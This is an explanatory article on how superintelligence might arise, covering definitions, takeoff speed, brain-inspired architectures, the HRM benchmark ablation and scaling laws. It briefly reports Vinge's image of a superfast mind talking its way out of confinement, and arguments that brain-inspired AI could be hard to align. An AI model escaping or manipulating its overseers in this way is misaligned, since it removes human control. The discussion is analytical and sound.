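# Paths to superintelligence: brain-inspired design, self-improving AI and the enhancement of human minds

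## What is superintelligence, and by what routes might it arise?

Superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every cognitive domain. The definition covers any kind of mind, including a computer program, a brain copied into software, a person with altered biology, or a large group of people and machines that acts as one. None exists yet. For decades the idea interested mainly a few mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, notes that many of the largest AI organisations, including DeepMind itself, now aim within ten years to build AI that equals a human being.

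### Where the bar sits

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a short essay, *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) described a general intelligence that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain". His 2014 book of the same title softened "every" to "virtually all", according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, the notes of an online group that read the book. The softer version is more sensible, because a machine that outdid every living scientist and strategist would still count as superintelligent even if it wrote poor poetry.

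Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less demanding standard than superintelligence. It refers to AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and Genewein and colleagues use the median human for the comparison. Current models already beat most people at some tasks but fail at others, so the researchers expect the first AGI to already be superhuman at many things.

Their bar for superintelligence is much higher than Bostrom's. A system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and must do so at least ten times faster. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 because better tools make people more capable, and without a cut-off date humanity could always match a superintelligence by building one and using it. AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, fail the test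 because each is superhuman in only one domain. A system that was only at expert level in every field would fall somewhere between AGI and superintelligence on this scheme.

Behind these rough markers stands a formal measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could pose and gives simpler tasks more weight. In symbols:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

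Here π is the agent, μ ranges over all the tasks, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates the task, and V is the agent's expected reward on it. No computer can calculate the score exactly, and Genewein and colleagues do not try. They use it because it puts AGI and superintelligence on a single continuous scale, so their argument does not depend on a precise threshold for either.

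### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's book distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence as different ways a mind can exceed ours. The reading group discussed the chapter on these forms in *Superintelligence 5*.

Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does. The prisoner gets through a year of thought while about 32 seconds pass outside, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually talk his way out.

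Collective superintelligence comes from many minds organised so that together they outperform any one of them. A research institute does this on a modest scale, since it can handle problems that no single polymath could. A superintelligent version might consist of millions of copies of a human-level AI that share what they learn.

Quality superintelligence is the hardest kind to picture, because it involves better thinking rather than faster thinking or more minds. A quality superintelligence would be to a person roughly what a person is to a dog. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind run at enormous speed for a thousand dog-years would produce any human insight, but he suggested that the result might be different if the mind were rewired first.

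Vinge called superintelligence that is merely faster than a human mind "weak superhumanity" and complained that most speculation assumed it. Bostrom argued in 2009 that better mental architecture and learning algorithms are harder to predict than extra speed or memory, and may matter more. The distinction also matters for the routes to superintelligence. A technique that yields more copies of a human-level mind immediately increases the number of minds, but people who agree about all the technology can still disagree about whether it also produces a better kind of intelligence.

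### Three lists of routes

A route to superintelligence is a distinct technical way it could arise. Vinge named four in 1993: computers that "wake up" with superhuman intelligence, large computer networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user becomes superhumanly intelligent, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He took the routes that involve humans more seriously than most later writers did, because he thought evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in building a human. Improving on people should therefore be easier than finding out what people are and then building a machine that is all of that. Of the projects he listed, he thought the Internet was moving fastest.

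Bostrom's book describes five routes. Four are slightly altered versions of Vinge's, and the fifth is whole brain emulation, meaning software that reproduces a particular brain's wiring and dynamics closely enough to behave as it does. According to *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, a guide in diagrams, he thought brain-computer interfaces unlikely to produce superintelligence, expected at most a weak form from enhanced biology, and believed only AI and emulation could produce the full form. He explained in The Conversation that machines can process far more information than any cortex, however enhanced, so smarter people would mainly hasten the day machines overtake them. This comparison of how far each route can go answers only part of Vinge's argument, which was about which route is easier to start on.

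The DeepMind list, the newest of the three, also has four entries, but all four concern AI:

- scaling up computing power, models and data;
- a shift to a new kind of algorithm;
- groups of AI agents that act as a single, more capable agent;
- recursive self-improvement, in which AI contributes to the making of better AI, which then contributes more.

| Kind of route | Vinge, 1993 | Bostrom, 2014 | Genewein and colleagues, 2026 |
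|---|---|---|---|
| Designed or trained software | Computers that "wake up" | Artificial intelligence | Scaling; new algorithms; recursive self-improvement |
| Software copied from a brain | Not listed | Whole brain emulation | Not listed |
| Many minds working as one | Networks together with their users | Networks and organisations | Groups of AI agents |
| People joined to computers | Intimate interfaces | Brain-computer interfaces | Not listed |
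| Improved human biology | Biological enhancement | Biological cognition | Not listed |

The sources in the table asked different questions, so it doesn't show that brain emulation and human enhancement had dropped out of serious consideration by 2026. Vinge and Bostrom asked how anything smarter than a human could arise, starting from the world as it was. Genewein and colleagues asked how AI would continue to develop once AGI exists, whenever that may be. Answering their question doesn't require covering other ways to reach human level, and they offer no argument against emulation or enhancement. Their report mentions copying a human brain into a computer, but as something that even a superintelligence might be unable to do. It also briefly mentions the brain as a model for engineers, including chips that imitate neurons among its examples of what a new paradigm might involve.

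Genewein and colleagues' list also splits one entry on Bostrom's list into several. This is useful because scaling, new algorithms and self-improvement differ greatly in how predictable they are. They think only scaling has a historical record long enough to fit a forecast to. They consider a new paradigm nearly impossible to predict and self-improvement unprecedented. They expect progress on all four routes at once, with gains on one helping the others.

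Experts have disagreed sharply about which routes deserve attention. Bostrom and Vincent Müller ran a survey asking which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports that 46% of participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence chose whole brain emulation, while none of the respondents from the 100 most-cited AI authors did. The survey is more than a decade old and left out the biological routes, so it is evidence of little more than a split between communities.

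Vinge and Bostrom both argued that having several routes to superintelligence makes it more likely that at least one will succeed. How much more likely depends on whether the routes would fail for the same reason. Vinge pointed out that all four of his routes except biological enhancement depend on better computer hardware. At a workshop in 1992, a minority of participants conjectured that single neurons compute far more than most people believe, which could have left the computers of the day ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. If they had been right, the three routes that depend on hardware would have stalled together.

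### Takeoff, and a formula for its speed

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence. It is commonly called fast if it takes days to months, and slow if it takes years to decades. Bostrom used three categories, according to *Superintelligence 6*: fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). A three-month takeoff is therefore fast in common usage but moderate in his. The speed matters because it limits how people can respond. Legislatures can act within a decade, but within a week people can only carry out plans they already have.

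The length of a takeoff depends partly on how superintelligence is defined. Someone who counts a mind as superintelligent once it beats the best individuals will report a shorter takeoff than someone who waits until it beats whole research fields, even if both watch the same events. Genewein and colleagues use a demanding definition and think, with low confidence, that AI will probably either stall before AGI or pass fairly smoothly into a weak form of superintelligence. Their forecast sets aside the case in which AI research automates itself and progress speeds up sharply, which they say nobody can rule out.

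For the speed of a takeoff Bostrom proposed a simple relation:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how much effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory puts in 100 units of effort a year and each point of capability takes 20 units. The system gains 5 points a year. If superintelligence lies 50 points above human level, takeoff lasts ten years. If the laboratory doubles its effort to 200 units and the difficulty stays the same, the system gains 10 points a year and takeoff lasts five years. But if the easy improvements run out as effort increases, so that each point takes 40 units, the system gains only 5 points a year and takeoff still lasts ten years.

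Something close to this last case has happened in the chip industry. Keeping up Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers today as it did in the 1970s, according to work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others cited by Genewein and colleagues. If the pace of improvement stayed the same, recalcitrance must have risen 18-fold along with effort.

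Unlike human chip designers, an AI that does research can be copied. Genewein and colleagues think that expanding a workforce of such AIs about twentyfold could take hours if its owner gave it priority over other work, or weeks if the owner had to install new machines. The AI then does part of the work of improving itself, which is the central idea in the argument for an intelligence explosion that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965.

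Bostrom's formula does not settle whether this will happen, and its weakness is that recalcitrance cannot be measured directly. In practice, people infer it afterwards from how much progress a given effort produced, which is too late for a forecast. But anyone using the formula to argue for a fast takeoff has to specify which of its two terms will change. One participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* applied this test and found Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff weak. The reasons to expect low recalcitrance were mostly untapped resources, such as idle computers and unread text, which AI developers had probably already used and could exploit only once. The case therefore depended entirely on a huge rise in optimization power.

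### Speed is one question and warning another

The speed of a takeoff does not determine how much warning precedes it. A total solar eclipse, for example, darkens the sky within minutes, yet astronomers can predict it centuries ahead. Brain emulation, one route to superintelligence, needs three technologies (scanners to image a brain, software to turn the images into a model, and computers to run it), and Bostrom observed that the order in which they mature determines how much warning people get. The last step could be equally abrupt whichever technology matures last.

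Even a ten-year takeoff could be well under way before anyone agreed that it had begun. Genewein and colleagues doubt that people would recognise a superintelligence if they were given one. Everyday tasks would not reveal it, and no existing benchmark measures general ability above the human level. Early data would not help much, because the forces that speed research up and those that slow it down both grow exponentially, and near the start it is hard to measure which is growing faster.

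Some changes are both quick and unforeseen. In the reading group's discussion, a commenter gave the example of Nimbus, a cipher whose designer believed that breaking it would take 2^128 steps. Less than a year after it was published, cryptanalysts broke it in about 2^10 steps, or roughly a thousand. The designer's estimate had been wrong, and no trend line would have shown it. Vinge expected superintelligence to arrive like this, perhaps surprising even the researchers, whom he pictured protesting that they were "just tweaking some parameters". He thought the moment of arrival could be a surprise even though he expected the general idea to be commonplace by then and gave a range of dates.

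The speed of each route to superintelligence depends on its slowest step. AI systems doing research at superhuman speed must still wait for their experiments to finish and for factories to make their chips, so beyond a certain point faster thinking saves almost no time. Estimating how much warning there would be on each route means finding something measurable that changes before superintelligence arrives, and asking who is in a position to measure it.

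## How would one design a mind from what is known of the brain?

The human brain is the only working example of a fully general intelligence, and engineers can copy it more or less closely. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence and the Importance of Nanoscale Neural Probes*, distinguished AI that adopts certain key features of the brain's architecture from whole brain emulation, which copies a particular brain. Emulation requires an enormous amount of detail, but researchers don't have to know what every detail is for. Adopting only key features requires less detail and probably less computing power, but researchers have to understand which features make the brain intelligent.

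The brain is still only partly understood, and designers copy it at different levels of detail. Some borrow a single learning rule and design the rest however they like. At the other extreme, engineers build chips whose circuits fire like neurons. The designs that copy the least have so far had the most practical success, and copying the brain more closely doesn't automatically make a design more capable.

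### Principles taken from neuroscience

Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, and three colleagues traced the debts of modern AI to brain research in a 2017 review, *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*. One of their clearest cases is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from reward by trial and error. Psychologists who studied conditioning had found that an animal learns when a reward surprises it and stops learning once it expects the reward. The computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto turned this idea into an algorithm that corrects a prediction by the size of the surprise:

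δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the total reward the program predicts from its current situation, r is the reward it receives next, and V(s′) is the total it predicts from the new situation. The factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the program predicted 5, received 1, and now predicts 6 more, with γ at 0.9. The surprise, δ, is 1 + 5.4 − 5 = 1.4, so the program raises its estimate for the old situation by some fraction of 1.4. In the 1990s neuroscientists noticed that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like δ, and the brain-inspired algorithm helped to explain their activity. The neurons fire in a burst at an unexpected reward, do not respond to a fully expected one, and pause when an expected reward fails to arrive.

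Replay has a similar history. While an animal rests, its hippocampus, which it needs to form new memories, repeats patterns of activity from recent experience. This may allow the cortex to learn gradually from events that happened only once. DeepMind's Atari-playing program of 2015 stored its recent moves and trained on random samples of them. This let it use each experience many times and broke up the long runs of nearly identical frames that make learning unstable. Hassabis and his co-authors say that theories of memory in the mammalian brain directly inspired the method, although the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had already used replay in 1992.

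Attention in AI is more loosely based on the brain. People look at one part of a scene after another, and some networks of the early 2010s copied this by processing an image as a series of glimpses. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, uses a different process that is also called attention. It compares each word with the other words available to it, all at once, and draws most heavily on those that match best.

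Each of the three ideas became useful once somebody restated it as a short algorithm that engineers could test without reference to the brain. Anthony Zador and colleagues think engineers can still borrow plenty from the brain. In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023) they point out that most of evolutionary time went into sensing and moving, which animals do easily and machines do badly. They propose an "embodied Turing test" in which an artificial animal must match the behaviour of a living one. An artificial beaver, for instance, would have to build a dam. Sceptics reply with the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods given more computing power have usually overtaken designs based on human insight.

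### Soar and other architectures built from functions

A cognitive architecture is a fixed design of memories, learning rules and control processes meant to produce general intelligence. Its designers copy what the mind does and leave aside how neurons do it. Soar, which dates from the early 1980s, is one of the two oldest and most widely used. In *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, Laird (2022) states the hypothesis behind Soar, that there are enough regularities above the level of neurons to capture how the human mind functions. Soar therefore stores most of its knowledge as symbols and rules.

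One of Laird's examples is a robot that has to get to another room. Suppose it is in a hallway with two doors. In the input phase, its sensors add their readings to working memory, a graph of symbols that describes the situation and the goal. Rules whose conditions match then fire in parallel. Some add to this description, for instance by inferring from a distance reading that nothing blocks the way. Others propose operators, Soar's term for actions the agent could take, in this case one for each door. Further rules attach preferences to the proposals, such as "better than" or "reject".

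When no more rules fire, a fixed procedure uses the preferences to select one operator. Application rules for that operator then place a movement command in a buffer, and the output phase sends the command to the motors. The cycle then starts again with new input.

If the robot has no rule about which door is better, the two proposals tie and Soar registers an impasse. It opens a substate, a separate workspace with its own preferences, and runs the same decision cycle inside it. There the robot can use an internal model of its actions to simulate going through each door and compare how close each leaves it to the correct room. If the left door wins, the substate returns a preference for that door, the tie disappears, and Soar deletes the substate. If somebody shut the right-hand door before the comparison finished, Soar would drop the proposal to use it and the impasse would end.

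Soar learns from the episode by a process called chunking. It traces back through the reasoning in the substate to find the facts about the original situation on which the result depended. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. The next time the robot has the same goal in the same hallway, the rule fires immediately, somewhat like a habit, and no impasse arises that would require slow deliberation.

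Laird explains that chunking requires the decisions in a substate to be deterministic, so Soar doesn't use it where choices depend on numerical estimates of reward. Soar also has no automatic way of acquiring the general facts in its semantic memory, although an agent can store them deliberately or start from an existing database. Recent projects use language models to fill such gaps. In *CogRec* (2025), a system for making recommendations, Soar passes its impasse to a language model and chunking turns the answer into a permanent rule. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to write Soar rules from ordinary language. Its worked example is the puzzle of measuring out water with two jugs, whose best solution takes five decision cycles. Both projects help with Soar's lack of knowledge, but they make it depend on the language model's accuracy, and a wrong answer stored as a rule would keep causing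 errors.

Laird (2022) explains in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* that the developers of ACT-R, the other long-lived architecture, mainly want to model human behaviour, while Soar's want to build capable agents. ACT-R therefore limits working memory to a fixed set of small buffers and fires a single rule in each cycle, whereas Soar puts no limit on working memory and lets many rules fire at once. An ACT-R model often has to store intermediate results in long-term memory and retrieve them later, and retrieval is slower for items it has used rarely or not recently. These restrictions help ACT-R reproduce human memory limits, but they are mostly a handicap for anyone trying to exceed human ability.

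Other architectures start from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and they compete for access to a workspace with very limited capacity. The workspace then broadcasts the winning information to all the other processes. Stan Franklin's LIDA program follows this scheme closely. Pieces of information compete for attention, rather than possible actions as in Soar, and the broadcast of the winner triggers both learning and the choice of an action. Rufin VanRullen and Ryota Kanai suggested in 2021 that a shared internal code could serve as the workspace for separately trained neural networks, so that a vision network and a language network could use each other's results.

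OpenCog Hyperon, a project led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is the least brain-like of these designs. It stores facts, goals and programs in one large graph, so programs can rewrite one another. Logical inference, evolutionary search and neural networks all work on the same graph. Goertzel hopes this will produce "cognitive synergy", in which one method helps when another gets stuck. The 2023 overview of Hyperon by Goertzel and colleagues mainly describes a design and a research programme, and whether the synergy appears at scale has yet to be measured.

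Cognitive architectures have produced working systems. Laird lists Soar agents in robots, computer games and large simulations, with abilities that include planning, language and several forms of learning. But these are separate demonstrations, and each needed its own stock of knowledge. After four decades, they show no trend of rising general ability that a forecaster could extrapolate.

### LeCun's world model, cost module and planner

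Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, also divides the mind into functions but wants a machine to learn most of them. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) he proposed a system in which a perception module estimates the current state of the world, a world model predicts what each possible action would lead to, and a cost module scores the predicted states by how bad they are. An actor then searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost:

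choose a₁ … a_T to minimise Σ C(s_t), where s_(t+1) = W(s_t, a_t)

Here s is the state, a is an action, W is the world model and C is the cost. One part of the cost is built in and fixed, and LeCun compares it to the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear and other emotions. The other part is a critic that learns to predict future costs. With practice, the system can also train a quick reflex that imitates the planner's results, much as chunking lets Soar avoid repeating earlier reasoning.

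Most of the difficulty lies in the world model. A video contains many details that no system could predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. LeCun's answer is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It turns both the present and the future scene into compact internal descriptions and learns to predict the second description from the first, so it can ignore the leaves. The network could make perfect but useless predictions by describing every scene identically, so the training method has to keep the descriptions informative.

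Meta tested part of the plan in 2025 with a model called V-JEPA 2, which it trained on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. With the model planning their movements, robot arms picked up and moved objects in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. This is good evidence that a learned world model can be used to plan short tasks, but V-JEPA 2 is still far from the general agent described in the 2022 paper.

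LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and co-founded AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) states the same aim as the 2022 proposal, to build world models that learn abstract representations of sensor data and leave out whatever is unpredictable. The company has chosen the healthcare company Nabla as a partner. In September 2026, its co-founder Michael Rabbat said AMI was still researching and building, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Saudi newspaper Okaz in *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*. He gave no product plans or timetable.

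The technical evidence from 2026 is mixed. Tech Times reported that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May supported JEPA's training target but also showed that current models remain brittle. LeCun and Randall Balestriero made a bolder claim in a paper they put online on 29 October. According to *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve...* (Cadot, 2026), the paper claims that a small, well-trained model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. Even if others confirm this, it concerns only the quality of the picture and doesn't test the cost module or long-range planning.

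LeCun goes much further in public. At Sciences Po in Paris in September he said that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026). JEPA's success would not prove this, since both approaches could work. He also argues that his design would be safe. According to VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*, he told Newsweek that once such systems have their goals, "the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". That is true of the planner as designed, but it chooses the actions it predicts will best meet those goals, so it will still carry out a bad plan if its world model is wrong or its designers specified the wrong goals.

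### Theories of the cortex

The designs above borrow the brain's functions but don't specify how the cortex carries them out. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of the research company Numenta, starts from the cortex. It looks surprisingly uniform, and in 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle suggested that all of it runs the same basic procedure, in small vertical units called columns. Hawkins estimates that a person has about 150,000 of them. In his Thousand Brains theory, each column learns complete models of objects, whereas in a conventional account it detects a small feature and passes the result to a higher level.

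When a hand explores a coffee cup, the column that serves one fingertip receives a sensation, such as a curved edge, and tracks where on the cup the finger is. It stores the two together in a reference frame, a kind of map attached to the object. As the finger moves, the column rules out stored objects that don't fit the sequence of sensations and places. Columns serving other fingers do the same, and by voting they can identify the cup after a single grasp.

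Hawkins believes that columns use a version of the brain's grid cells, which help an animal keep track of its position, and that the same machinery organises abstract ideas. In 2016 Alexandra Constantinescu, Jill O'Reilly and Timothy Behrens found some support for the second point when they detected a grid-like signal in people mentally navigating a "space" of bird shapes with varying necks and legs. This is far from showing that every column contains such a map.

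The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Numenta, has turned the theory into a program called Monty. In tests published in 2025, Monty learned 77 household objects by moving a simulated sensor over them, and could then recognise an object and work out its orientation. It learns quickly from few examples. The tests cover the part of the theory about perceiving objects and include nothing like reasoning about mathematics or politics.

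In his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, divides the brain into a subsystem that learns and one that determines what we want. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum, and makes up about 96% of the brain's volume. Byrnes thinks it starts life with no useful knowledge and acquires it from experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Evolution specified it in detail, and it supplies the innate drives, including hunger, pain, curiosity and the roots of social feeling.

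The steering subsystem has no concept of a lemon or a debt, so it is unclear how an innate reaction could become attached to a learned idea. Byrnes proposes that part of the learning subsystem is trained to predict the steering subsystem's signals. When someone bites into a lemon, the brainstem makes their mouth water. A predictor learns which thoughts tend to come before that signal, and soon thinking of a lemon is enough to make their mouth water. The same mechanism could attach dread to a letter from the bank.

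Byrnes and Zador disagree about how much of the brain's ability is innate. Zador has argued that animals do too much too soon after birth to have learned it, so the genome must encode useful rules for wiring up the brain. Byrnes can accept that newborns are competent, but he attributes most of that competence to the steering subsystem. If the cortex is one general learning procedure repeated many times, researchers trying to build a mind might need to find only that procedure, and Byrnes does forecast a sudden takeoff. If intelligence depends on many evolved circuits, they would have to recover those circuits one by one.

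Eth recounts Bostrom's argument that brain-inspired AI is more dangerous than either AI designed from scratch or a copied human brain. It would be messier than AI designed from scratch, and so harder to align with human values, and it would lack the compassion of a copied human brain. Byrnes's division explains how that compassion could be missing. A laboratory could reproduce the learning subsystem and build a highly capable machine without knowing how to write the drives that make most people care about one another.

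### Spiking neurons and brain-like chips

Some engineers build chips that copy how the brain physically works. A biological neuron adds up its inputs over time and sends a brief pulse, or spike, when the total passes a threshold. The artificial neurons in these neuromorphic chips do the same, and they are mostly idle and use little energy until a spike arrives. The chips also keep memory next to the circuits that compute, whereas a conventional processor spends much of its energy moving data between the two.

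Intel's Hala Point, completed in 2024, is among the largest computers built from brain-like chips. It has 1.15 billion artificial neurons on 1,152 chips and draws at most 2,600 watts. A human brain has about 86 billion far more complicated neurons and runs on about 20 watts. These computers are also hard to train. The standard method for training neural networks calculates how a tiny change in each connection would alter the result, but these artificial neurons signal in spikes, which either happen or don't, so tiny changes usually alter nothing. Researchers get round this by substituting a smooth curve for the spike during training. Better chips would reduce the energy needed to run a brain-like mind, but someone would still have to design it.

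Ideas from spiking networks can also run on ordinary hardware. In 2025 researchers at the company Pathway described the Dragon Hatchling, a language model made of neuron-like units that interact locally. It keeps its short-term memory in connections that strengthen when the units at both ends are active, a rule neuroscientists call Hebbian learning. The researchers reported that it matched GPT-2, a language model from 2019, when both had the same number of parameters, from 10 million up to 1 billion. This shows that a more brain-like network can learn language, but it is not yet a reason to expect an advantage over the best transformers. *BDH-CQ* (2026) continues this line of work with a model that reasons by repeatedly updating its internal state.

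### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 a brain-inspired design appeared to have such an advantage. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented a network of the same name (HRM) with 27 million parameters, which is tiny by the standards of language models. Its test was ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows two or three examples of a transformation, and the solver has two attempts at applying the same rule to a new grid. HRM scored 40.3%, while OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a much larger model of early 2025, had scored 34.5%.

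The researchers at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence and their colleagues say they took three principles from the brain: a hierarchy of areas, different speeds at different levels, and feedback connections. HRM has a fast low-level module L and a slow high-level module H, each with its own internal state z:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x) at every step

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L) once every T steps

Here x is the puzzle. L works on details for T steps while H stays fixed, then H updates using the result, which gives L a new problem to work on. The network repeats this for N rounds and reads its answer from H. An ordinary recurrent network, one that feeds its state back into itself, tends to settle after a few steps, and further steps change almost nothing. In this design, each update of H sets L changing again, so the network gets N × T useful steps.

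An outer loop runs these modules repeatedly. After each full pass, HRM has a draft answer, and a learned signal determines whether it stops or feeds its internal state back in for another pass. During training, the network also receives a correction after each pass. Both modules are standard transformer blocks with identical designs, and Wang and colleagues note that they don't correspond to particular brain rhythms.

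They also looked for a resemblance between HRM and a real brain. In the mouse cortex, activity in higher areas varies along about 2.25 times as many independent dimensions as activity in lower areas. In an HRM trained on Sudoku, their measure of dimensionality was 89.95 for the H module and 30.22 for the L module, a ratio of 2.98. An untrained HRM showed almost no difference between the modules, so training had produced the gap. The researchers call this evidence correlational, so it leaves open whether the brain-like pattern helps HRM solve anything.

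ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested HRM on puzzles it had kept offline and published the results in August as *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on the first version of the benchmark, which ARC Prize called impressive for so small a model, though not state of the art at the time. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 it scored 2%, which ARC Prize did not consider meaningful progress. The testers then ran an ablation, removing or changing one part of HRM at a time to see which mattered.

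| Change to the system | Effect on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer of the same size in place of the two modules | Score within about 5 points of HRM's |
| Two passes of the outer loop instead of one | 13 points higher |
| Eight passes instead of one | Score doubles |
| No training on puzzles outside the evaluation set | Falls from 41% to 31% |
| 30 altered copies of each puzzle for training instead of 1,000 | Within 4% of the best score |

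The hierarchy that made HRM famous contributed little. Even the 5-point gap may overstate its value, because HRM used more computation than the transformer and nobody had tuned the transformer for the task. Most of the benefit came from the outer loop, mainly from its use in training. A network trained with repeated refinement did over 15 points better than one trained without it, even when the testers allowed it only one pass. Wang and colleagues had reported that HRM more than doubled the score of a plain transformer, but their comparison introduced the hierarchy and the adaptive outer loop together, so it couldn't show which was responsible.

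The brain may have contributed something, since feedback was one of the three principles and feedback in a broad sense is what worked. But engineers already had that idea. ARC Prize points out that the Universal Transformer, an earlier network, combined a refinement loop with a learned decision about when to stop. The ablation used only ARC puzzles, so the hierarchy may still help with Sudoku or mazes, where HRM's reported results were even more striking.

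Later work has mostly dropped HRM's hierarchy but kept its loop. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model uses a single network of 7 million parameters that revises its answer up to 16 times. It reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the 2025 contest. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) attributes HRM's gains largely to recurrence. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) is among the newest attempts to simplify the design further.

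These small models need a fresh round of training before they can attempt an unfamiliar puzzle, a limitation that their scores don't show. A person who has never seen an ARC puzzle can start on one straight away. When HRM answers a puzzle, it receives one grid and a code identifying the puzzle, rather than the puzzle's examples side by side. It has to learn during training which transformation belongs to which code, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose code was missing from its training. The Tiny Recursive Model depends on the codes just as heavily, and *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that its accuracy falls to zero without the correct one.

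The episode also shows how long it can take to judge a claimed breakthrough. Sapient had released its code, the model was small, and ARC Prize ran its verification on ARC-AGI-1 for $148.50. Even so, about ten weeks passed between the paper and the ablation, during which posts on X about HRM drew more than 4 million views. A much larger system that its owner kept secret would be harder to check, and outsiders might not learn for a long time whether its abilities came from a new principle or from a familiar one used well.

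## Can today's neural networks get there by scale and numbers alone?

The main alternative to designing a mind is to train a large, general-purpose neural network and keep scaling it up. Companies add connections, training data and computing power, and in recent years they have also given their models more computing time for each question. This could lead to superintelligence in two ways. A single network might improve until it exceeds the best people at nearly everything, or enough human-level systems working together might outperform any human organisation.

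### The bitter lesson and its limit

The classic argument for scale is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a two-page essay by the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern several times. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helped at first. Then progress levelled off, and a more general method that could use more computing power overtook theirs.

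The machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. About 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning then beat those methods with even less built-in knowledge. Sutton argues that this happens because computing keeps getting cheaper, while researchers tend to design as if the computing power available to them were fixed.

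But more computing power is not enough by itself. Genewein and colleagues point out that raw search fails in virtually every realistic problem, including chess. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking ahead ten moves for each side means examining roughly 10^31 sequences. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and would have needed about a million billion years. Even a computer ten times faster could not look one player's move further ahead in the same time. Deep Blue beat Kasparov because it could also skip hopeless lines and judge a position without playing it out.

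Later programs learned that kind of judgement from their own games. This fits Sutton's view that researchers should build in only the methods for finding good shortcuts and let the machine find the shortcuts itself. But people still had to invent those methods, so the history he describes supports investing in general methods that can use more computation, without showing that today's methods will keep working all the way to superintelligence.

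### Scaling laws and effective compute

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to past training runs to relate a network's error to the resources that went into it. For a language model, the error measures how badly it predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen. In its simplest form the law is:

error = a · C^(−b)

C is the amount of computation used in training, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Suppose b is 0.05, close to the value OpenAI researchers reported in 2020. Ten times as much computation then lowers the error by about 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times as much. The improvement is steady, but each step takes many times more computation than the one before.

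The other resources have to grow as well. In 2022 DeepMind trained a language model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. It beat a DeepMind model four times its size that was trained with about the same computation but much less text.

Progress has continued despite these costs because the resources have grown exponentially. Genewein and colleagues multiply three annual growth rates:

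1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Three kinds of growth multiply to give the growth of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. The first is the growth in computing power per dollar, which has held for about six decades. The second is the growth in spending on AI hardware over the last decade. The third is the growth in algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. For instance, engineers have needed only about a third as much computation each year as the year before to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Genewein and colleagues round the combined growth down to a factor of 10.

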